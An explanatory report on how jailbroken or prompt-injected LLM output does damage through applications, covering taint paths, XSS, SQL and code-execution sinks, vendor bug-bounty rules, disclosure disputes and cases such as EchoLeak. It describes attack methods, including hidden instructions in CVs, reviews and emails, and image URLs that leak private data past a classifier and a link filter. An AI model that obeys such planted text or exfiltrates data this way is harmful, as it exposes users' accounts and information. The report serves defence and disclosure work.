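# How a jailbreak causes harm through an application: unescaped rendering, executed code and unreviewed publication

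## From a harmful text to a harmful effect

A large language model (LLM) is a program that receives text, called a prompt, and generates more text in reply. Its developer trains it to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or for abuse aimed at a real person. A jailbreak is a prompt whose wording gets past that training. The output is still only text. Its effect depends largely on the software that receives it, because companies now build LLMs into applications that display replies on web pages, turn them into database queries, run them as programs or post them in public.

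An imaginary online shop runs its support assistant on such a model. The shop's developers have written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation, to limit the assistant to polite answers about orders and returns. A customer jailbreaks the assistant, and it replies with an abusive sentence about a named person, followed by some working code. If the chat window shows the reply as plain characters, the only effect is that the customer reads something unpleasant. Elsewhere in the shop's systems, the same reply could delete records or run inside an employee's browser. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, similarly observe that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent (a model that operates other software) with permission to write to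 a database.

### Who controls the input

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's primary user, who sends it crafted queries and needs no other access.

Prompt injection is a wider term for text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A user can type such text, for instance to override the shop's system prompt. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads, so the attacker may never open the chat. In NIST's scheme, the attacker needs control over a resource that the application will feed to the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in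 their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the system may process that sentence as an instruction.

Writers often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it for jailbreaking. Under Willison's test, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else. Jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model. The categories still overlap in practice. Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be the goal of a prompt injection, and NIST describes indirect injections that contain a jailbreak.

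Who gets hurt depends partly on who controls the input. An attacker can plant text in a product review that the assistant reads while helping a different customer. The text then takes effect in that customer's session, and NIST notes that the primary user is the victim in many such cases. When a customer jailbreaks the assistant, that customer has asked for the output, and harm to other people comes either from what the customer does with it or from where the application sends it.

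### Tainted paths

NIST lists output handling as a separate risk because an application may insert a model's reply into a web page or use it to build a command that runs without human supervision. The model turns an input into an output, which then passes to a sink. The sink is the component that finally acts on the output and produces the effect, such as a browser, a database, a code interpreter or a posting interface.

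Security engineers already had a method for chains like this one, called taint analysis. An analyst marks data from an untrusted origin as tainted and follows it through the program's variables and functions to see whether it reaches a sensitive operation, called a sink. The analyst removes the mark only where the program checks the data or makes it harmless. A route from an untrusted origin to a sink without either step is a tainted path. Flaws of this kind long predate language models. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) lists research on them in C programs, operating-system kernels, web applications and firmware, and treats model output as a possible new source of untrusted input for existing sinks.

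The customer's message to the shop is tainted. Passing it through the shop's assistant does not clear it, so the reply is tainted too, although it is easy to mistake for the shop's own text. Under the rule in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), anything a model writes after reading untrusted content stays tainted until an explicit procedure outside the model clears it. The rule is this strict because no general procedure can determine whether a given text influenced what the model did next.

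Measurements suggest that a model's input usually influences its output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the points at which open-source programs call a model, across 2,103 families of code repositories. The model copied most pieces of input into its output, rewrote them or used them to settle a decision. Only 12–14% had no visible effect, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them, or refused. Refusal can therefore stop input from influencing the output, but a jailbreak is an input for which refusal fails, so the shop cannot rely on refusal against a customer who has found one.

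Standard tools handle this step badly. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* that CodeQL and Semgrep, two established code-analysis programs, never treat the value returned by a model call as a source of tainted data, so they miss every path that runs through a model. Marking all replies as tainted produces false alarms instead. This policy scored 47.5% on F1, which penalises both missed flows and false alarms, while a method that classifies what each call does with each input scored 81.7%. False alarms waste the time of an analyst who has to read the warnings. They matter less to the shop's developers, who can put a check directly in front of the sink and apply it to every reply, tainted or not.

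The form of a model's output also affects whether it causes harm. Xu, Cheng and colleagues describe a published flaw in the personal assistant OpenClaw, CVE-2026-22175 (a CVE is a public identifier for a known software vulnerability). If the model turned an attacker's message into a tool call, a structured request for other software to act, the agent ran the content as an operating-system command. If the model had written the same content as an ordinary sentence, no part of the program could have executed it.

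MITRE's *CWE-1426*, a 2024 entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, compares such cases to second-order SQL injection, in which an application stores hostile input and later builds it into a database command, treating it as its own data. According to MITRE, many real flaws that people report as prompt injection appear to be ordinary injection in which the hostile input comes from a model's output. MITRE cautions that there may be too few cases with enough detail to establish a pattern.

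### The confused deputy

The damage hostile text does depends on the permissions of the program that receives it. A confused deputy is a program that can be steered by someone who lacks its permissions. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no authority to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output. According to Hardy, the compiler drew authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and had no way to indicate which one it was using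 for each file. The code had been correct until the company gave the compiler that extra permission.

The shop's assistant is in much the same position. A customer cannot query the order database, but the assistant can, because the shop gave it an account there. A reply shaped by the customer's words therefore takes effect with the shop's authority. David C considers language models a harder case than Hardy's compiler. Hardy could fix the compiler's design by replacing file names with capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A model cannot be fixed in a comparable way, because it does not separate instructions from data in a prompt and only predicts the next token. David C therefore calls it "inherently confusable" and advises developers to judge the impact of an attack by the worst that someone could do with direct access to the model's tools.

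*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines the classic web vulnerabilities one by one and concludes that the model usually does not create the flaw, but carries an attacker's influence to components that accept model output without checking it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes models as intermediaries that spread older web flaws, and criticises earlier work for treating the model as the final target. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also attacked seven models in a test application built to be vulnerable, and found that susceptibility varied substantially. The choice of model therefore affected how often an attack succeeded, although the application's design determined whether there was anything to exploit.

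### Improper output handling

The application's share of the fault is usually called improper output handling, a name from OWASP, a community organisation that publishes software security guidance. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the risk as insufficient validation, sanitising and handling of model output before it passes to other components. Validation tests whether the output has the form the next component expects. Sanitising removes the dangerous parts of formatted content and keeps the harmless formatting. OWASP also recommends escaping, or output encoding, which rewrites special characters so that a program shows them as text instead of interpreting them. Since users can influence what a model writes, OWASP likens careless handling to giving them indirect access to additional functions. The 2026 edition keeps the category, which comes last in the list in SC Media's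 *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

OWASP separates improper output handling from overreliance, which is depending too much on the accuracy or appropriateness of what a model writes. If the assistant tells a customer that the shop accepts returns for sixty days when the limit is thirty, and the customer believes it, that is overreliance, and escaping the output would not correct the error. An accurate reply can also be mishandled. A customer who is building a website might ask the assistant how to write a piece of web markup and get a correct answer. If the shop's page then interprets that markup instead of displaying it, the shop has handled the output improperly, even though nobody attacked the application.

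### One reply in five places

Now suppose the customer's jailbroken reply, with its abusive sentence and lines of code, goes to several parts of the shop in turn, and the code happens to suit each one.

The plain-text chat window displays the code as text without running it. The customer has read an insult they were trying to get, which AI companies' reporting rules generally treat separately from security vulnerabilities. If the reply had contained usable instructions for making a poison, the danger would come from what a reader could do with them, and displaying the text differently would not remove it.

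The shop also copies conversations to a web page where staff review complaints. If that page inserts the reply as markup, the code runs in the browser of an employee who never spoke to the assistant, with whatever access that employee has. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another person's browser as if it belonged to the site. If the page escaped the reply, the browser would display the code as text instead of running it.

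A reply that runs as a database query can affect every customer's records. Suppose the shop lets customers ask about orders in ordinary language and has the assistant write the queries. OWASP describes a user of such a feature who asks for a query that deletes every table. If nothing checks the query, the database deletes them. An account that could only read that customer's orders would have prevented the deletion. This is the principle of least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions its task requires.

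An assistant that calculates refunds by writing short programs needs a code interpreter to run them. If the interpreter runs on the shop's server with no isolation, the customer has remote code execution (RCE), the ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine. The code's access to files, passwords and other servers depends on whether it runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network addresses and resources code can use, and on how strict that sandbox is.

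On the shop's public social media account, the code is only unwanted text. The abusive sentence causes the harm, because the shop has published it under its own name. Escaping and sandboxes would not prevent this, since no program has processed the text incorrectly. An employee who read the post before it went out would have caught it.

### From one attempt to a thousand

Some illustrative figures show how far apart a harmful text and a harmful effect can be. Let each jailbreak attempt succeed with probability p = 0.005, or one in 200, and let the attempts be independent. A single attempt then fails with probability 0.995, and a thousand attempts all fail with probability 0.995^1000, which is about 0.0067. The chance of at least one harmful text is

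1 − (1 − p)^1000 ≈ 99.3%.

The shop should expect about five such texts. If a sink acts on only 2% of them, an attempt leads to an incident with probability 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001. The chance of at least one incident in a thousand attempts is then 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, and in ten thousand attempts it is about 63%.

Cutting either probability to a tenth brings the 9.5% down to about 1%, but the two are not equally easy to cut. NIST reported in 2025 that models remained highly vulnerable to direct attacks, and it suggested designing systems on the assumption that a model will produce malicious output if malicious people have access to it. At some sinks, a developer can cut the probability to much less than a tenth. David C notes that with parameterised queries, which send the database its command and the user's data separately, the database can never interpret the data as an instruction.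 However, if text is dangerous simply because someone has it, the 2% no longer applies and the relevant figure is the 99.3%.

Independence is a poor assumption, and it can make the estimate too high or too low. If one wording in 200 always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is still 0.5%, but a customer who picks one wording at random and sends it a thousand times has only a 0.5% chance of ever succeeding. An attacker who learns can do better than independence predicts by dropping wordings that fail, varying those that nearly work and repeating those that succeed. The 2% is also unreliable, because it describes harmful texts that reach a sink more or less by accident, and an attacker who knows about the staff web page will write text to target it.

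Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and colleagues. The paper tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using adaptive attacks that were adjusted from one attempt to the next. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One method needed only 32 sessions of five rounds each, far fewer than a thousand tries. In a separate contest with a $20,000 prize fund, 500 human participants defeated every defence. A measured p of 0.005 therefore describes only the attacks tested. NIST similarly warns that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find.

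David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an attack by trial and error, and recommends logging failed tool calls so that the shop has a chance to notice the early attempts before one works.

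## How companies separate a bad answer from a security vulnerability

Companies that sell AI products have to decide which reports from outsiders who have made a model misbehave describe a security vulnerability. Many of them run bug bounties, programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws privately, and the rules of these programmes set out which flaws the company will pay for. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI use nearly the same criterion. They usually accept a report if an attacker can reach somebody else's data or account, and usually reject it if the attacker has only obtained forbidden text.

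### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft's 2023 *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* based the severity of a manipulated response on how the product used it. A response that only the attacker saw was out of scope. Microsoft rated the severity higher if the product showed the response to other users or used it to make decisions that affected them.

Microsoft's current table sorts prompt injections by their result. An injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click at least once, the rating drops one step to important. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft treats the result as a content-related issue and assesses it separately.

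Suppose the online shop used this scale to rate an attack in which someone plants an instruction in a product review, and the assistant reads it while helping another customer. If the assistant immediately sends that customer's address to the attacker, the flaw is critical. If the address leaks only after the customer clicks a link, the flaw is important. If the assistant only becomes rude about the product, the shop has a content issue. The model followed the attacker's instruction in all three cases, and the rating depended on what the shop had allowed the assistant to do.

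Some cases are harder to classify, such as when the attacker makes the assistant quote a false returns policy to the other customer without stealing data or performing an action. In 2023, Microsoft gave weight to a manipulated response reaching another user, but its current critical and important ratings mention only data theft and privileged actions. Microsoft would therefore probably treat the false policy as a content issue rather than a security vulnerability.

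Those two ratings have not changed since 2024, but Microsoft has added "Content" to the document's title and a section on content-related issues. The section covers hate speech, self-harm, election misinformation and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, among other categories. Microsoft decides whether each of these reports is in scope for investigation but does not rate its severity. It considers how deep the model's answer went, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. In 2023, Microsoft directed researchers with out-of-scope findings to the affected product's feedback channel. It now invites reports about safety and societal harm, so a harmful answer can lead to an investigation.

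### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google has excluded jailbreaks since it first offered rewards for flaws in generative AI. The criteria in Google (2023) covered prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account, but not jailbreaks "in your own session", for which Google already had a separate reporting channel.

Brown and Jaycox (2024) gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact on users hard to assess. Google rewards the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be an infinite number of jailbreaks for any model, so fixing them all could be infeasible.

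Only the point about the user's own session concerns harm, and there Brown and Jaycox argue that the impact is hard to assess, not that there is none. The other two points are about running a reward programme. A company that pays per bug needs to count bugs and close them. If the shop's staff page fails to escape replies, the fault is in one place in the code, and once it is corrected, every later report of it is a duplicate. A jailbreak has no comparable location in the code. Brown and Jaycox accept that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects", and announced plans to fund research on them, including how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates.

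In October 2025 Google gathered its AI rules into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in flagship products, such as Search and the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 in the standard tier, which includes the developer tool AI Studio. It pays up to $15,000 in either tier for an attack that leaks sensitive data. Multipliers can raise the top payment to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

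Some prompt injections are in scope, although both outlets reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were not. The German news site heise online noted that an injection still qualifies if the victim cannot see it and it changes the victim's account. Google also pays for some attacks that work through displayed content, such as planting lasting HTML on a Google-branded page, where other people see it without a warning that a user supplied it. The attack has to be convincing enough for phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or other secrets. Such content is dangerous because visitors trust the site that displays it.

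### OpenAI and the 50% rule

OpenAI started a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, for risks that do not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. Even this program excludes jailbreaks, and it does not reward results such as rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or perform a harmful action, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. The top reward at launch was $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

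*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the 50% threshold as far too high, because an attack can do substantial damage even if it works only once. The objection is stronger when an attacker can make many attempts. If an injected email hijacks an agent 10% of the time, and an attacker sends it to 50 people whose agents respond independently, the chance of at least one success is about 99.5%.

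The threshold is easier to defend as a way of checking reports. Brown and Jaycox describe Google staff who fail to reproduce a reported attack and cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries. If an attack works half the time, a tester has a 97% chance of seeing it in five independent tries. If it works once in a hundred, the tester needs about 345 tries for the same chance. The forum post quotes programme rules that are less strict than OpenAI's announcement. Under these rules, OpenAI accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

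OpenAI may also reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw gives a direct path to user harm and OpenAI can take discrete steps to fix it. A report of something harmful can therefore still fail if nobody can identify a specific fix. This need for a specific fix resembles Google's worry about endless jailbreaks.

### Text that needs only a reader

The distinction vendors draw between a bad answer and a security vulnerability works well for an abusive reply that only the customer who asked for it can see. It works less well for text such as usable instructions for making a poison, which stay dangerous however the application displays them. A person, rather than a browser or interpreter, acts on these instructions, so the developer cannot prevent the harm by sandboxing the software that handles the output.

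OpenAI and Anthropic accept this argument for some subjects, since both pay for jailbreaks in private programmes. OpenAI first ran the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) on its ChatGPT agent in July, then repeated the exercise for GPT-5 in September. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required researchers to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that works across many requests. Starting from a clean chat, the prompt had to get the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. A successful attempt produces only text in the researcher's own session and involves no victim's account or data. The same result would be out of scope in the public programme.

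In July 2026 OpenAI made its biology campaign an ongoing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. The new reward is more than six times the $7,500 maximum that the public safety programme offered at launch. It also exceeds the $30,000 that OpenAI normally pays at most, before bonuses, for a critical security flaw in a core product (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), though exceptional security findings can earn much more. Rewards also reflect how difficult a flaw is to find, so they don't directly measure harm, but they do show that OpenAI takes some text seriously regardless of what software receives it.

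Anthropic divides the work in a similar way. Its public bounty policy, posted in May 2026, covers infrastructure and code, and directs jailbreak reports to a separate email address. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Researchers who find cross-site scripting or SQL injection have to report it outside that program.

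These programmes concentrate on universal jailbreaks and biological weapons, where one success could help someone injure many people, so they do not show that every forbidden answer is a serious danger. The danger of an answer also depends largely on whether the reader could already have found the information elsewhere. Microsoft's CBRN category, for instance, covers only information that is not readily available to the public.

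Anthropic makes this comparison explicit in a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and has four axes:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops at zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same discovery today would score zero for capability gain, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. None of the scoring axes concerns the application that displays the answer.

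Encouragement of self-harm does not fit this scale. The danger comes from urging a distressed person to hurt themselves, not from giving them new information, so a message is no safer because similar ones already exist online. Such messages also undermine the argument about the user's own session, which assumes that the user is an attacker who chose the output, because here the user may be the person harmed. Microsoft includes self-harm among its content categories. The OpenAI and Anthropic biology programmes do not address it, and a prize for universal jailbreaks would be a poor way to find it, because a vulnerable person may receive such a message without trying to bypass any safeguard.

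The argument that jailbroken text could do damage is stronger than the evidence of how much it has done. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports suggest that violent and criminal groups find the text useful, but don't establish how much it added to what those groups could have learned elsewhere.

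### Whether other channels are enough

Vendors can accept that some text is dangerous and still argue that people shouldn't report it through a vulnerability programme. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) make this case for Google in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. They want people to report harmful content through each product's feedback function because it records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a reasonable answer to the trouble Brown and Jaycox had reproducing reports.

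Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback function and found it inadequate for reporting a serious jailbreak. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, but cannot describe the method that produced it. Google does not acknowledge the report or let the user track it. A separate form for legal complaints carries a warning that Google may take no action. They also dispute Google's view that such problems need long-term work, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

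Their experience with xAI (now SpaceXAI) was worse. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This shows that a company can name a channel for reporting jailbreaks without anyone visibly answering the reports. However, it is one report to one company, and both writers work in AI safety research and want a new reporting system.

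*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% provided no way to report a vulnerability of any kind. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

The private programmes address some of these complaints and create others. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted by OpenAI or Anthropic must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, researchers can't disclose even jailbreaks the company has already fixed unless the company consents. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that a researcher may be unable to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. They also point out that developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to understate how severe a failure is. Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose, because publishing a working jailbreak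 before the developer has blocked it could help someone use it.

Anthropic has tried a more open arrangement for cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, and can publish the finding after coordinating the date with the company. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have supported bounties for bypassing AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The two agencies compared these bounties to the disclosure programmes that make ordinary software more secure.

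The companies and their critics have not agreed on who should judge the severity of a harmful answer, or by what standard. Anthropic's scale is a draft and covers only cyberattacks, while Microsoft gives content issues no severity rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would grade reports, notify every affected developer and publish how long each took to fix the problem. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a jailbreak reported through a feedback button leads to a fix.

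## Model output displayed as web content

An application usually displays a model's reply on a web page first. Vendors often count flaws there as vulnerabilities under their rules, because a page that mishandles a reply can expose the viewer's account or data. Most of the problems arise because browsers normally run the scripts they find in a page and fetch images from whatever addresses the page gives, without asking the user.

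### From Markdown to the page

Chatbots tend to write in Markdown, which marks formatting with plain characters, such as asterisks around a word to make it bold. Suppose the online shop's assistant tells a customer in bold type that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday. A Markdown converter turns the asterisks into HTML, the markup language of web pages. The shop's code inserts that HTML into the page, and the browser shows the bold text and loads any images and runs any scripts the HTML contains.

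Markdown also lets a writer include raw HTML, which many converters can copy unchanged into their output. This suits someone writing their own blog, but in a chatbot it lets anyone who can influence the reply put markup into the page. TanStack, which publishes a Markdown library, describes its raw HTML option as an "explicit trusted-content boundary" and warns developers not to enable it for untrusted content unless they sanitise the result.

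The Markdown converter should do the escaping. It turns Markdown's own notation into formatting and escapes any raw HTML, so the customer sees that HTML as literal text. If the shop escaped the converter's output instead, the customer would see the tags meant to make "Tuesday" bold.

Sanitising should happen after the Markdown is converted to HTML, because the sanitiser has to examine what the browser will receive. A check on the original Markdown can pass text that looks harmless until the converter turns it into a link or an image. HackerOne's *Secure Markdown Rendering in React* advises developers to sanitise immediately before they insert the HTML, since any later change could make it unsafe again. Many chat pages display a reply while the model is still writing it, so they convert and insert the growing text repeatedly and have to sanitise it each time.

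The correct escaping depends on where the output will be used. OWASP recommends encoding that fits the context, because different characters are special in HTML and in a database query. A template that the server evaluates also has its own rules.

Popular web frameworks escape text by default, so a developer who wants formatting has to turn escaping off. React provides dangerouslySetInnerHTML for this, and Ember provides htmlSafe. Both make the page treat a string as markup without checking it. Despite its name, htmlSafe only records the developer's claim that the string is already safe. Two of the flaws described below, in new-api and Discourse, came from using these functions on a model's output.

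### Why the script runs in the attacker's browser first

If a customer jailbreaks the shop's assistant into writing a script, and the chat page runs it, the script runs in the customer's own browser with the customer's own access. The customer gains almost nothing, since browser developer tools already let people run scripts on any page they visit. Google's argument for excluding jailbreaks in a user's own session applies well here.

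The attacker may not need a jailbreak either. Models routinely write scripts for web developers and have no particular reason to refuse a request for one. GCVE's *GHSA-299V-8PQ9-5GJQ* (2026) reproduces the advisory for such a case, CVE-2026-25802, in new-api, an open-source gateway to language models. Its playground, a page for trying out models, showed a live preview of any HTML that a model wrote. A tester asked for a script that would redirect to Google. The model correctly wrote a complete web page to do this and explained how to save it as a file, but the playground ran the page at once and sent the tester's browser to Google.

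The playground also saved the conversation, so the script ran again whenever the user reopened it. According to the advisory, users would be at risk if someone altered the model service to return hostile code. This is a reasonable worry for a gateway, which relays replies from models that other people operate. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.10.8-alpha.9, but the advisory does not describe the change. As a workaround, it suggests sanitizing the HTML and putting the preview in a sandboxed frame, which the browser keeps separate from the rest of the page.

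An attacker can harm someone else only if the model's reply reaches that person's browser. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian distinguish reflected XSS, in which the page runs a script as soon as the model replies, from stored XSS, in which the application saves the reply and later shows it to another user. They class a flaw in DeepSeek's chat page as reflected. The page interpreted the model's reply as markup, so a script in the reply could read the login token in the user's browser. Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, reports that this could lead to a full account takeover, but only if the hostile reply appeared in the victim's session. An attacker can make it appear there by planting text in something the victim asks about, or by sending a link that opens the assistant with a pre-filled prompt. A hostile reply can also reach other people when staff view saved replies or users share conversations.

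### Replies that reach staff

Discourse, an open-source program for running discussion forums, had a feature that used a model to triage posts and flag some for staff to review in a queue. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27740* (2026), Discourse displayed the model's raw output in that queue through htmlSafe without adequate sanitising. An attacker could publish a post containing a prompt injection that made the model return a script. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27740* (2026), which carries the project's own description, adds that the script ran when an administrator or moderator opened the flagged post.

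The feature therefore sent the attacker's script to the people with the most power over the forum. Developers expect hostile markup in posts because strangers write them, but are less likely to expect it in a model's comment on a post.

Discourse patched three release lines and suggested disabling the AI triage scripts as a temporary workaround. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-27740*, a page written with AI, describes the patch as escaping the model's text before it enters the page template. That would be a suitable fix, because a moderator does not need working HTML in an assessment of a post. The flaw is rated medium severity, at 5.1 out of 10, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its March 20, 2026 assessment.

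Discourse had similar trouble with the small preview its forum shows when a user links to a shared AI conversation. OSV's *CVE-2026-32243* describes how a script in the conversation's title ran in the browser of anyone who viewed the preview. NixOS's *Discourse Vulnerable to Stored XSS via Shared AI Conversation Onebox* lists a workaround, limiting the groups that may share conversations. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-54142* lists the same workaround for an earlier flaw, which Discourse repaired in 2024, that let HTML from a shared conversation leak into the page showing the preview. Each piece of text in a preview needs its own escaping, including short ones that a developer might not think of as content.

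### Replies to a victim's own question

Indirect prompt injection can put a script into the reply to a victim's own question. Drupal, a website management system, has an AI module that lets people chat with a model-driven agent. According to the advisory for CVE-2025-13981 (Drupal, 2025), the module did not sufficiently filter the model's responses, so an attacker could put a prompt injection into user-generated content and cause XSS when the model read it. At the shop, an employee might ask for a summary of the product reviews and get one with a script in it.

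In its advisory *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2025), Drupal scored the risk at 13 out of 25 and classed exploitation as theoretical. It told site owners to upgrade to version 1.0.7, 1.1.7 or 1.2.4, but the advisory does not describe how the code changed.

A July 2026 advisory for another module, Drupal's *AI SEO/GEO Analyzer* (2026), describes the same kind of path more fully. The module sent a page and its comments to a model and asked for a report on how well the page would do in search engines. It converted the model's Markdown to HTML and stored the result for privileged users to read. The report never went through Drupal's filtering pipeline for user content, so the module "relied on the LLM output being safe". A visitor who could post a comment could therefore try to run a script in an administrator's browser.

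Drupal treats the unpredictability of prompt injection as a mitigating factor, because any given attempt may fail. This unpredictability offers less protection when an attacker can leave many comments or when staff run the report often. It still slows the attack, because an attempt has no effect until someone generates a report and someone opens it.

### Leaks without a script

Drupal's AI module needed two more security releases in 2026. In March, Drupal's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) warned that previewing model-written HTML could expose secret communications from the request to the model. It listed information disclosure but did not mention XSS. In June, a second advisory with the same title covered both information disclosure and XSS in the same previews (CVE-2026-13234). Neither advisory explains how the secrets would leak, but a page can leak data without running any script.

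When a page contains an image from another server, the browser requests it by sending that server the image's full URL. A URL can contain almost any text after the server's name, and servers normally log the URLs they receive. Suppose the shop's assistant reads an attacker's review while helping a customer whose postal address is in the conversation. The assistant follows an instruction in the review and adds an image to its reply, with a URL that points to the attacker's server and includes the customer's postal address. When the page displays the reply, the browser requests the image, and the attacker reads the postal address in the server's log. This works even if the image doesn't exist, in which case the customer sees at most a broken picture.

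A link can carry data in the same way, but it normally sends nothing until the user clicks it. Rehberger points out that programs such as Slack, Discord and Teams may open a link automatically to build a preview. In these programs, a link can leak data as readily as an image.

Rehberger calls data leaks through images one of the most common security flaws in LLM applications, and lists eleven products that had one, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard and GitHub Copilot Chat. Some of the repairs were incomplete. OpenAI added a check on image addresses to ChatGPT's web page, but its mobile apps still lacked the check in December 2023, and so did the macOS app it released in 2024.

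Willison (2025) calls the conditions for such a theft a "lethal trifecta": the system has access to private data, reads hostile text, and can send data out. Many assistants need the first two to be useful. An email assistant, for example, has to read both private messages and messages from strangers. The data is often sent out through an image that the assistant did not need to display.

### EchoLeak

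Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and chats and adding them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Only employees can query it, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email along with the company's internal documents. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) shows how a single email could make Copilot send private data to an outside server (CVE-2025-32711).

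"Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to click on anything, though they still had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The researchers therefore wrote the email to cover many ordinary workplace topics. The attack could steal anything in the model's context at that moment, including the chat history and anything else Copilot had retrieved. Several controls should have stopped the attack.

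Microsoft used a classifier to screen content for prompt injections before it reached the model. This could work only if hostile instructions looked different from ordinary mail. Ravia's email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system, so the classifier let it through. Work emails often contain instructions to the reader, so a classifier strict enough to catch this one might also block much legitimate mail. Ravia also blames a shortage of realistic training examples, and considers such emails difficult but not impossible to detect.

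Copilot removed external links from a reply before the user could click them. Its filter recognised the usual Markdown notation for a link but missed another valid notation, which the program that converted Markdown to HTML still turned into a link. Filtering the finished HTML would have avoided this particular mistake, because both notations produce the same kind of link there. At this point the researchers had an attack that worked if the victim clicked the link.

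**Automatic image loading.** The filter was also supposed to remove external images, but it had the same gap, so one oversight defeated the protections against both links and images. The image made the attack more dangerous because a user can decide not to click a strange link, but the browser tries to fetch an image as soon as the reply appears.

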